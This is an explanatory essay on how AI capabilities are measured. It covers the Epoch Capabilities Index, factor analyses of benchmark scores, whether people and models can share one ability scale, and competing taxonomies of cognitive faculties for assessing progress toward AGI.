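The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single dimension from the start. Epoch AI now calculates it from 41 benchmarks with the method of Ho and colleagues, which adds a steepness, α, to the curve from item response theory. With C for a model's capability and D for a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

The main problem is missing data. Ho and colleagues' data contain only 1,324 of 6,802 possible scores. Developers rarely run old models on new benchmarks, or new models on benchmarks that have become too easy. The method compares old and new models through other models that have scores on both kinds of benchmark.

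Suppose an old model scored 73% on an easy benchmark and a new model scored 73% on a hard one. A third model took both, with 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and both have a steepness of 1, the calculation goes as follows:

- The old model's 73% on the easy benchmark gives it a capability of 1.
- The third model's 88% on the easy benchmark gives it a capability of 2.
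- The third model's 50% on the hard benchmark means that the benchmark's difficulty equals the model's capability, 2.
- The new model's 73% on the hard benchmark gives it a capability of 3.

The new model is therefore 2 units ahead of the old one, although they never took the same test. But one linking model is not enough to determine the steepness of the hard benchmark. If the steepness were 2 instead of 1, the new model's capability would be 2.5 and its lead would shrink to 1.5.

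A computer estimates all the values together, choosing those that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, so that there would be enough links between models and benchmarks. The estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks, on which few models have scored well. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are probably too high.

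The resulting capability number correlates with time horizon, an outside measure of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The capability number accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while individual benchmarks typically accounted for 62%. However, both measures have risen steadily over the years, and any two quantities that do so will correlate.

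Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot fully describe a model, but they assume a single dimension, so their method cannot test how many there are. A model that is good at coding and poor with images will get a higher number if most of its results come from coding benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two would also double its influence without changing the questions. In these respects, the number is like an index. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics.

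### General capability and "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham used principal components analysis to look for further dimensions in the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its most important benchmarks all had positive weights of similar size, so the component looks like general capability.

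The second component was barely larger than expected from random data. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model carries out tasks on a computer, and negative weights to benchmarks involving video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

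These figures are approximate because many scores were missing. Burnham filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar models, which may have strengthened patterns already in the data.

Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers work on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. For example, a rich company might buy good training data for coding, law and translation, while a poorer one buys less of each. Scores in the three fields would then correlate even if none of the skills helped with the others. Thomson made much the same point about human tests in 1916.

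Burnham considers Claudiness a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become equally good at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also some evidence for it, although that training might help with other tasks too.

A better test would use an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. If scores on it rose with general capability, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the top models do badly on them, which would make the available benchmarks unrepresentative.

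In a more direct experiment, researchers could train several copies of one model further, each on a different skill, and then test every copy on all the skills. Extra training in law would also improve coding and translation in the deep world, but would improve only law in the contingent world. Which world we are in matters for forecasts, because in the contingent world developers have to invest in each skill separately to improve it.

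### Model size

The general factor might also be a by-product of model size. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the values that are adjusted during training and the usual measure of a model's size. Ryan Kearns investigated this in the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variation, and model size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

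Kearns then built a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence its scores along an S-shaped curve. This produced three main factors. The largest, with 41% of the shared variation, involves simple tasks such as counting objects. The second (36%) involves tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and the third (14%) involves keeping track of objects as people swap them. Each capability begins to improve at a larger AI model size than the one before. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size.

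The results do not quite support that. When Kearns kept the S-shaped curve but left size out, the three factors barely changed, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve, rather than the information about size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the level in human tests. Some of the remaining correlation may come from scale in a wider sense, since the number of parameters does not measure the amount or quality of a model's training data.

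Kearns also tested whether the new capabilities could predict results on a task left out of the analysis. Their average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a method based on principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The capabilities predicted better than the principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). One task, on sequences of events, accounted for about 70% of the average improvement. The three capabilities are therefore easier to interpret than one dominant factor, but their advantage in prediction is uncertain.

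### Six structures compared

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures. It used more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on the same leaderboard, which combines six benchmarks. In the table, misfit (the RMSEA statistic) measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between questions. Accuracy is the chance that a structure gives a higher score to a correct answer than to an incorrect one, for answers not used to fit it. Guessing would give 0.50.

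| Structure | Misfit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor above six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor beside six unrelated benchmark factors (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor beside six correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

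Some of these structures are nested, meaning that one is a simpler version of another. Removing the benchmark factors from the bifactor structure leaves one general factor, and removing the general factor leaves six unrelated benchmark factors, so comparing the three structures shows what each part contributes. Adding benchmark factors to a general factor raises accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95. Adding a general factor to unrelated benchmark factors doesn't improve accuracy, but it reduces misfit from 0.09 to 0.05, because unrelated factors cannot explain why scores on different benchmarks are correlated.

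The most flexible structure fits the data best but predicts new answers much less accurately, probably because it fits accidental patterns in the data. Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure but warn that benchmark factors need not be distinct abilities, since flexible structures still fitted well after the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random.

In the bifactor structure, the general factor rose consistently with model size. The factor for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, also rose, though less consistently. The factors for two reasoning benchmarks hardly changed with size once the general factor was accounted for. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that skills differ in how they improve with model size and the amount of training data.

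Models that used a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning, scored 1.82 units higher on the instruction-following factor and 1.03 lower on the factor for MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, but only 0.22 lower on the general factor. Developers can apparently change particular abilities a lot without changing the general one much, which fits Burnham's contingent world better than the deep one. But developers did not choose at random which models to tune, so other differences between the models could explain some of these gaps.

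Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by the general factor, after allowing for differences between the people and companies that had submitted them. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's own. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1%. A single score can therefore sort models roughly but is a poor way to pick the best one.

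### Why a population of models is different

Psychologists usually test separate individuals, but many entries on a model leaderboard are slightly altered copies of a few base models, or mixtures of them. Counting each as a separate case is like filling an intelligence study with hundreds of identical twins from a few families. The sample is effectively smaller than it looks, and any quirk of one family strongly affects the factors. Ilić and Gignac's results barely changed across samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, which suggests that copies did not create their general factor. But they judged similarity largely by the models' names and scores, so relatives with different names may have remained.

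Differences in how models are trained can also produce a general factor, even if the skills don't depend on one another. When a developer finds a better way to clean web text or train a network, its models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once. Models share much of their training data and many of their methods, but anything identical in every model cannot produce a correlation, because correlations come from differences. Commercial pressure may add to the effect, since companies can hold back models that do badly in internal tests.

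The steady growth of models has a similar effect. Among children aged 4 to 16, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have more of both. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing people with others of their own age. Most studies of AI benchmarks make no such adjustment and analyse small, old models together with large, new ones.

The correlation between two benchmarks can depend heavily on how much the sampled models differ in scale. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of its overall scale and an independent skill specific to that benchmark, with a variance of 1. If the models come from many years and scale has a variance of 4, the correlation between the benchmarks is 4/5 = 0.8. Among models from one year, scale might have a variance of only 0.5, and the correlation would be 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, even though the benchmarks and skills are the same.

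Epoch AI compared benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks from different categories, such as coding and mathematics, correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as those from the same category (0.79). But Epoch AI warns that these correlations may partly reflect the long period that some of the benchmarks cover. Results for METR's time horizons, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank those two models in the same order.

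The general factor can still be meaningful. If larger models really are better at nearly everything, one number can describe several years of progress well. But it may be of little use for distinguishing between this year's leading models, which are the ones a buyer has to choose between.

To study those differences, researchers would need models of similar age and training budget from independent developers. There are few of these, probably fewer than there are benchmarks, so any factors estimated from them would be unstable. The Open LLM Leaderboard does not solve this problem. It stopped accepting models in March 2025, and its organisers said that its benchmarks did not assess the ability to act as an agent. That ability was central to Burnham's second component, so studies of the leaderboard could not have found that component.

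## Can people and machines share one scale?

The general factor in people summarises differences among people, and the general factor in AI models summarises differences among models. Placing a person and a model on the same scale requires measurement invariance, meaning that test scores relate to the ability being measured in the same way in both groups. Without it, a person and a model with the same score can differ in that ability.

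### Equal scores, unequal abilities

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition that Meredith published in 1993. A test is invariant if

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the distribution of scores X, ξ is the ability and g is the group. Among test-takers of equal ability, knowing which are people and which are models should not help anyone predict their scores.

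Suppose people with memory ability ξ score 10 + 2ξ on average on a memory test, while models score 16 + 2ξ because the list stays visible in their prompt. A person with an ability of 5 and a model with an ability of 2 would then both average 20. The loading is 2 in both groups, a weaker condition known as metric invariance, so a 4-point gap between two models reflects the same difference in ability as a 4-point gap between two people. But we can't tell from the scores whether a particular person has a better memory than a particular model. If the loadings differed too, even the gaps would not be comparable.

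Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular human population, and Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers must check that the calibration holds for language models before reading their scores in the same way. They compare giving a human test to a model to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. The comparison is a little unfair to ability tests, because models do solve the problems in them, but the argument for checking calibration doesn't depend on it.

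*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three language models given a standard personality questionnaire tended to agree with both statements and their opposites. Their answers did not fall into the five traits found in people. The statistical fit was poor even where the answers were consistent, so a questionnaire can have good reliability and still fail invariance.

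For ability tests, researchers can check whether the same questions are difficult for people and models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* with more than 4,000 questions from medical, English and American college-admission exams. They calculated each question's difficulty from the answers of over 20 models and compared it with the difficulty for real students. The match was worse than when models guessed how hard students would find each question. Those guesses had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the true difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) also found little or no positive correlation between difficulty for models and for people in most of its data sets.

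Part of the mismatch may come from questions that nearly every model answers correctly, since these can't show which questions are harder for models. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that people's and models' errors correlate when difficulty is measured well, as with additions and anagrams. But people and models also differ in which kinds of task are harder for them. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 with models that process images. The children were relatively better at addition and the models at fractions. Children found it easier to rotate flat shapes in their heads, while models did better with three-dimensional ones.

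### Why one ability cannot fit both

Suppose the chance of success on every task rises with a single ability, θ, although the curve may differ from task to task. If a person does better than a model on visual puzzles, the person must have the higher θ and should therefore also do better on graduate science questions. If the model does better on those, no values of θ can explain both results.

In spring 2026, people could solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, while the leading models scored under 1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models scored 85 to 88%, while people with or studying for PhDs in other fields had scored 22%. The two tests rank people and models in opposite orders, and changing the shape of the curves or testing more people would not remove that contradiction.

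The same argument applies to two people, since a poet may beat an engineer on vocabulary and lose on puzzles. Models' abilities seem to be more uneven. In *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of cognitive functions, the gap between the best and worst functions averaged 9 points for groups of people and 45 for models. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because averaging over a group evens out individual strengths and weaknesses, whereas each model's scores are kept separate.

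One can still average the scores, as with agents' rewards in different environments, but the average does not measure a single ability. The argument also applies only to pairs in which each does better than the other on some tasks. If a model comes to outperform a person on every task, a single scale can again rank the two.

### Adding people to the Epoch index

In *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the single scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using published human scores and treating each group, or tier, of people as another model. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people ranked above experts in the subjects tested. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but had been hard for models, so the method treated success on them as a sign of great capability.

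The lab therefore dropped eight benchmarks that are easy for humans. The tiers then fell into the expected order, with average humans at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54 and domain experts at 2.54, just below GPT-5 at 2.81. But removing the tests on which two groups disagree is bound to make the rest look more consistent. Missing data had also contributed to the earlier, unexpected order. When the lab kept all the benchmarks and estimated the scores for tests that some groups had not taken, most of the expert tiers moved back above average humans.

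In September 2026 the lab published a version with four axes, which brought the excluded benchmarks back. It gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark four loadings, a₁ to a₄. In outline, the expected score is

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

where d is the benchmark's difficulty and c is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 when there are four options.

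Suppose a puzzle benchmark depends only on one ability, θ₁, and a science benchmark only on another, θ₂, each with a loading of 1, a difficulty of 1 and no credit for guessing. A person with θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0 scores 73% on puzzles and 27% on science. A model with θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 2 scores 27% on puzzles and 73% on science. With two abilities, the person can lead on one benchmark and the model on the other without contradiction.

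In the formula, a strong skill can make up for a weak one, unlike in process overlap theory's account of human reasoning. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark needs all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge.

The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend most purely on it. The last column describes the best models at the start of September 2026.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
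|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT (visual physics) | Probably above average humans and close to skilled generalists, but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, WMDP, FrontierMath | Above every human tier, with probabilities of 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but no leading model has taken the tests that best define this axis |

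The lab cautions that the science axis measures breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On WMDP's chemistry questions, people with PhDs in the field scored 43%, while the best model scored 81%. The result for fluid intelligence is probably out of date, since the best entry in the December ARC contest scored far above 60%, the lab's figure for the average person on ARC-AGI-2.

Four axes predicted scores much better than one. For each version, the lab added up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to scores left out of the calculation. The four-axis version's total was about 1,000 higher than the single-axis version's, with a standard error of 33, and 191 higher than a three-axis version's. A four-axis version without the lab's added assumptions had a total only 107 lower than the final one's, so most of the gain over one axis came from the extra axes.

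### How firm the four axes are

The data are very sparse. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. The human data consist of about 50 scores across nine tiers, two of which have only one score each. Since most of the data come from models, the gain in prediction may mainly reflect differences between models, so it is weak evidence that people are placed correctly on the scale.

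Each tier also combines results from different people. The "average human" is a group of online workers on ARC-AGI, nine non-specialists on one common-sense test and three volunteers on VPCT. Any one person's real profile could look quite different.

Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes. The lab first required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, and committees to be at least as good as their members, but the results still differed. The runs produced the same axes only after the lab also assumed that each new release in a family of models would probably improve on the last. Both assumptions are plausible, but they mean that the order of the human tiers is partly an input. An expert chemist could be worse than a generalist at visual puzzles, for example, but the first requirement rules that out.

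Even then, four of the ten runs reached another solution, which fitted the scores equally well. It used the same axes but placed the human tiers differently, on average 2.7 units lower on agentic capabilities and 0.7 higher on fluid intelligence. In that solution, the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence and close to passing every human tier on agentic capabilities. Whether models had overtaken the average person at abstract puzzles therefore depended on the solution chosen. The result for science was almost the same in both.

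The four-axis index also doesn't test measurement invariance. It gives each benchmark the same difficulty and loadings for people and models, so it assumes invariance on four axes, while the earlier version assumed it on one. A test would estimate these values separately for each group and compare them, but 50 human scores are too few for that. Data on individual questions would help. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study that estimated several skills at once from the answers of 155 people and about 70 AI systems.

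### Levels anchored to the human population

Romero and colleagues instead start with descriptions of what tasks demand. They use the 18 scales from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, on which a language model rates each question from 0 to 5 or more. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, also from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives examples for spatial reasoning. Copying text without regard to layout is level 0, picturing where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex device is level 5.

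The human population then supplies the unit. If a share p of the world's people would answer a question correctly, its level should be

L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1 and one in a hundred at level 2. Each step up makes success ten times rarer.

To check whether the same base suits every ability, Romero and colleagues used questions from school tests, reasoning tests and a British health study, all with known success rates. They grouped the questions by their most demanding dimension and measured how quickly human success fell as the rated level rose. The bases differed widely:

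| Dimension | Base | Success at level 4 compared with level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long a task takes) | 32 | About 1,000 times rarer |
| Attention | 17 | About 300 times rarer |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26 times rarer |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 3 times rarer |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 2.6 times rarer |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1.6 times rarer |

On the original scales, a model at level 4 in knowledge and comprehension would look equally advanced in both. The new bases suggest that far fewer people reach that level in knowledge than in comprehension. Romero and colleagues conclude that current models rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in other dimensions.

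The base for each scale is uncertain because it comes from a line fitted to at most five averages. For social reasoning, the line sloped the wrong way, so harder levels appeared easier for people, probably because there were few questions at the upper levels. The lines also start at different heights, so changing the base does not by itself make level 3 equally rare on every scale.

The weakest step is estimating how the whole world would do on these tests. Nobody has given them to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues used language models to make the estimate. For example, 19% of 15-year-olds in the international PISA study could calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The researchers gave the language model the question, this figure and a description of the students, and had it estimate the success rate for everyone alive, allowing for age,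 schooling and forgetting.

The researchers tested the method by asking models to predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 when the subgroup's rate was used without adjustment. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the error was 12 to 16 points, about the same as the 13 points without adjustment. The predictions also correlated less well with the true rates (0.53 to 0.71) than the unadjusted rates did (0.83).

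The errors on TIMSS varied between groups of countries. The correlation was about 0.59 in a cluster that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 in one that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. This is a serious problem for a scale anchored to the world population, because most people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method works best.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* calls the extrapolation "too fragile for now". It uses 13- to 14-year-olds' results on 183 TIMSS questions to define a hypothetical student who solves every question that at least 20% of pupils solve, and no others. Models passed this student in 2023 and 2024 on every group of dimensions where a comparison was possible. This claim is narrower than one about humanity, but it is based on real human results.

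Levels anchored to human results avoid part of the invariance problem, because those results set only the scale's unit and models need not think like people. But a question that few people can answer may be easy for a model that has read the answer. The level is then still useful as a measure of how rare success is among people, but it doesn't measure how much ability the model needed.

### An intelligence test for models

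Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave six leading models of 2024 most of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. They turned the items into text and images, and clinical psychologists scored the answers against human norms, which have an average of 100. The models scored 114 to 145 for verbal comprehension, 139 to 150 for working memory and 50 to 81 for perceptual reasoning, where five of the six were below the first percentile. The team left out processing speed because it saw no clear way to follow the procedures that the human norms require (*The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, the original 2024 report).

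GPT-4o scored 141 and 150 on two measures and 58 on the third, perceptual reasoning. The average is 116, which in a person would suggest moderately above-average ability at most things. But GPT-4o was far above average on two measures and far below on the third, so 116 doesn't describe its performance on any of them. A typical person would beat it on perceptual reasoning and lose on the other two.

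The separate scores are easier to defend as records of performance. They show that GPT-4o did better than nearly everyone in the norm group on the verbal questions and worse on the picture puzzles. Calling a digit-repetition score a measure of working memory is harder to defend, because a person has to hold the digits in mind, while a model can reread them in its prompt.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 models with openly available weights. In the digit-span test, the digits stayed visible to the models. Models correctly repeated nine digits forwards 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people, but they repeated three digits backwards correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Whether models or people have the better "digit span" therefore depends on which half of the test is used.

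Low scores can mislead too. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built harder tests in which the same kind of algebra puzzle appeared either as text or as a picture of balanced scales. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62% of the text puzzles but only 28% of the pictures, so much of its difficulty was with handling images rather than algebra. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% of both. Even on finding the missing part of a picture, where progress was slowest, Gemini models rose from 53% to 80%. These gains make it less likely that the weakness in visual tasks reflects a fundamental limit of the models' architecture, as the researchers suggest it may.

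### Comparisons that survive

Some comparisons between people and machines can be made without assuming that they share an underlying ability, such as how many questions a model and a group of people answered correctly under stated conditions. An employer deciding whether to use a model for a particular task often needs little more than that, provided the test resembles the work.

If a model does better than a person on every task in an agreed set, it also ranks higher on any weighted average of those tasks. This ranking holds for that set regardless of which abilities produced the scores. If the model does better on some tasks and the person on others, the ranking depends on the weights, and whoever reports the ranking has to justify them.

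Comparisons of errors also remain valid, because they test whether people and models work alike instead of assuming it. In one of Hou and colleagues' tasks, the test-taker says whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. Both people and models are more likely to report a match wrongly when the letter appeared at a nearby position instead. But models also wrongly report a match for 33% of other non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people, so the shared weakness doesn't show that they do the task in the same way.

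Current evidence does not support giving a model an IQ or claiming that it is a certain number of points ahead of an expert in general ability. To support such claims, researchers would need anchor tasks with the same difficulties and loadings for people and models. They would have to choose these tasks using one sample of people and models and check them on another, because dropping tests until the order looks right, as with the eight benchmarks, would prove very little.

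## What would a family of metrics have to cover?

If one scale cannot hold both people and machines, researchers need several and have to choose them. Fulbright asks them to identify all the important characteristics of the information that thinking transforms, but gives no rule for deciding what belongs on the list. Without a rule, a family of metrics could keep growing. Four conditions for admitting a metric seem reasonable:

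- Need: some real tasks go badly without the thing it measures.
- Distinctness: it is not an existing metric under another name.
- Separate change: something can raise or lower it without moving the other metrics equally.
- Range: it gives a meaningful value for more than one kind of system, such as people and AI models.

The accuracy and precision scores from the shooting-range experiment are not distinct, because the two shares they are based on always add up to 100%. A high correlation between two metrics is a weaker reason to reject one of them. People who score well on memory tests usually score well on reasoning tests too, but the surgery that ruined Henry Molaison's memory left his IQ intact.

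In his OECD chapter *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo treats two abilities as separate if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. This criterion is easy to meet, since one can imagine a machine that adds but cannot subtract, so he also keeps the list to a manageable length, which is a matter of judgement. A real case such as Molaison's is better evidence that two abilities are separate than an imagined one.

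Abilities can change separately without being completely independent. If vocabulary and reasoning help each other grow, as mutualism holds, lessons in one will improve both. They would still need separate metrics unless they always improved at the same rate.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The fullest recent list comes from Google DeepMind. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, wanted a way to judge how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to require the full range of human cognitive abilities. They drew on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to identify eight basic faculties:

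- Perception: taking in and processing information from the senses
- Generation: producing speech, text, movements or computer actions
- Attention: focusing on particular stimuli, thoughts or parts of a task
- Learning: gaining knowledge, skills or understanding through experience, study or instruction
- Memory: storing and retrieving information over time
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles
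- Metacognition: knowing about one's own thinking, and monitoring and controlling it
- Executive functions: planning, suppressing habitual responses and switching between ways of thinking

Two composite faculties combine these. Problem solving means finding effective solutions in a particular domain, and social cognition means interpreting social information and responding appropriately. Each faculty contains narrower abilities. Memory, for example, includes remembering to do something later and discarding outdated information.

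The taxonomy covers what a system can do without specifying how, so a model can have a memory score even if it stores information quite differently from a brain.

The composite faculties are the hardest to justify as separate metrics. Problem solving relies on planning, reasoning and learning, so a system that improves at those should also solve problems better. Researchers could justify a separate score by showing that systems with the same eight basic scores still differ in problem solving, perhaps because some combine their abilities better.

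### From tasks to a profile

Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage protocol. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks, each aimed at a specific ability. The tasks should vary in format and in how difficult people find them, and they should stay private so that models cannot train on them. An independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.

Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school degree. Burnell and colleagues want to sample widely, but they also want to predict performance in real situations, which often require abilities that people fully develop only in adulthood and hone through schooling.

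This choice affects the results. Suppose a system outperforms 40% of adults who finished upper secondary school and 80% of those who didn't, and the two groups are equally large. The system would be below the median of the proposed sample but would outperform 60% of all adults. Both figures are correct, so anyone who claims that a system is "above the average person" has to specify which people they mean.

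In the last stage, testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but the people in the lower half vary from one faculty to another. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, only about one person in eleven would score at or below a system exactly at the median on all ten faculties.

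The published profiles are of hypothetical systems because some of the tests do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many good benchmarks for other faculties are public, so models may have trained on them. No one has yet shown how each faculty affects performance in real work. There are good theoretical reasons to think that each faculty is needed, but this is still a hypothesis.

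### Four lists compared

The table compares Hernández-Orallo's list of 14 abilities with Google DeepMind's faculties, the broad abilities of CHC theory and the characteristics that Fulbright wanted to measure. The matches are approximate, and a dash means that a list has no separate entry for that area.

| Area | Burnell and colleagues | Hernández-Orallo | CHC theory | Fulbright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
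| Senses | Perception | Visual processing; auditory processing | Visual processing; auditory processing | – |
| Action | Generation | Sensorimotor interaction; navigation | – | – |
| Language and knowledge | Within perception, generation and memory | Comprehension and expression; communication | Reading and writing; crystallised intelligence | – |
| Attention | Attention | Attention and search | – | – |
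| Memory | Memory | Memory processes | Short-term memory; long-term storage and retrieval | – |
| Learning | Learning | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | – | How easily people learn from information |
| Reasoning | Reasoning; problem solving | Quantitative and logical reasoning | Fluid intelligence; quantitative reasoning | – |
| Planning and control | Executive functions | Planning, decision making and acting | – | – |
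| Self-knowledge | Metacognition | Metacognition and confidence assessment | – | – |
| Other people and emotion | Social cognition | Mind modelling and social interaction; emotion and self-control | – | Emotional effect of information |
| Speed and resources | Outside the ten | Outside the 14 | Processing speed; reaction time | Gain and work per unit of time or energy |
| Other | – | – | – | Order, value and importance of information; level of thinking |

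The three lists of abilities all include sensory processing, memory and reasoning. Fulbright's list hardly overlaps with them because most of its entries describe information rather than the thinker. He complains that metrics ignore the value of information, and the other three lists don't address this. A model could score very well on the abilities in those lists and still work on trivial questions.

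The CHC abilities come from data on how people's test scores correlate. This is a strength, but factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests cover and in which people differ. The blank cells in the CHC column therefore aren't evidence that planning or self-knowledge is unimportant. Hernández-Orallo adds that different abilities may look like one because they correlate in our species. Similar abilities may also look separate because different parts of the human brain handle them.

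He built his own list by merging related entries from five others: one each for human abilities, animal cognition research and the main fields of AI research, and two of skills proposed for general AI. The result is therefore based partly on data, partly on theory and partly on convenience. Google DeepMind's list comes from theory and expert judgement, supported by experiments on particular faculties.

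The close match between the Google DeepMind and OECD lists is weaker evidence than it seems, because both draw on the same psychological research and Burnell and colleagues thank Hernández-Orallo for his feedback. Agreement between independent groups that classified the same tasks without seeing each other's lists would be better evidence.

Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate each faculty, but Hernández-Orallo thinks it is difficult to build a test that measures only one ability in every kind of system. He prefers to record how much each test depends on each ability. His approach looks more practical, because a task that isolates one ability in people may not do so in models. For instance, the algebra puzzles drawn as balanced scales partly tested how well Gemini 1.5 Pro handled images.

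### Cognitive dark matter

The benchmark gaps may affect how AI develops as well as how it is measured. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that AI progresses where training data and metrics are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce. The title refers to human brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. For instance, people put plenty of finished text online but leave little record of noticing a mistake and changing their approach.

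Mineault and colleagues name six such areas:

- metacognition
- cognitive flexibility, or adapting when the rules change
- lifelong learning
- abductive reasoning, which moves from observations to a new explanation
- social and common-sense reasoning
- emotional intelligence

In one example, leading models of late 2025 were asked to build a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but often set up impossible positions. Claude Code could have checked the positions with a chess library it had already loaded, but it kept repeating a failing strategy.

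They also surveyed 37 benchmarks from the launch reports of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Nearly all tested functions in which AI had made partial progress, such as planning and logical reasoning. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires cognitive flexibility, and a customer-service benchmark that requires social reasoning.

This survey is less informative than it seems. The lowest of its three tiers contains functions that AI research has "rarely explored", so they would have few benchmarks almost by definition. Poor performance could also cause the shortage, if developers leave out tests on which their models do badly.

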